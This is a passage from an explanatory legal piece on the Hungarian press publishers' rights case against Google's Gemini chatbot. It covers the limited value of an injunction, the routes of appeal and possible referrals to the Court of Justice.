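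An order to stop using the articles would have almost no effect. Everything Gemini could have used during the period of the claim was published by 31 May 2024, so the press publishers' right in it expires by the end of 2026. To get a useful order against future use, Like Company would need to show a continuing threat to its newer articles.

Either side could appeal to the Budapest court of appeal and then ask the Kúria, Hungary's supreme court, to review the case on points of law. Any of these courts could refer further questions to the Court of Justice if its judgment left something important unclear, such as what makes a safeguard "effective". Courts in other member states could apply the judgment to other chatbots and may decide what counts as an adequate safeguard before the Hungarian courts do.
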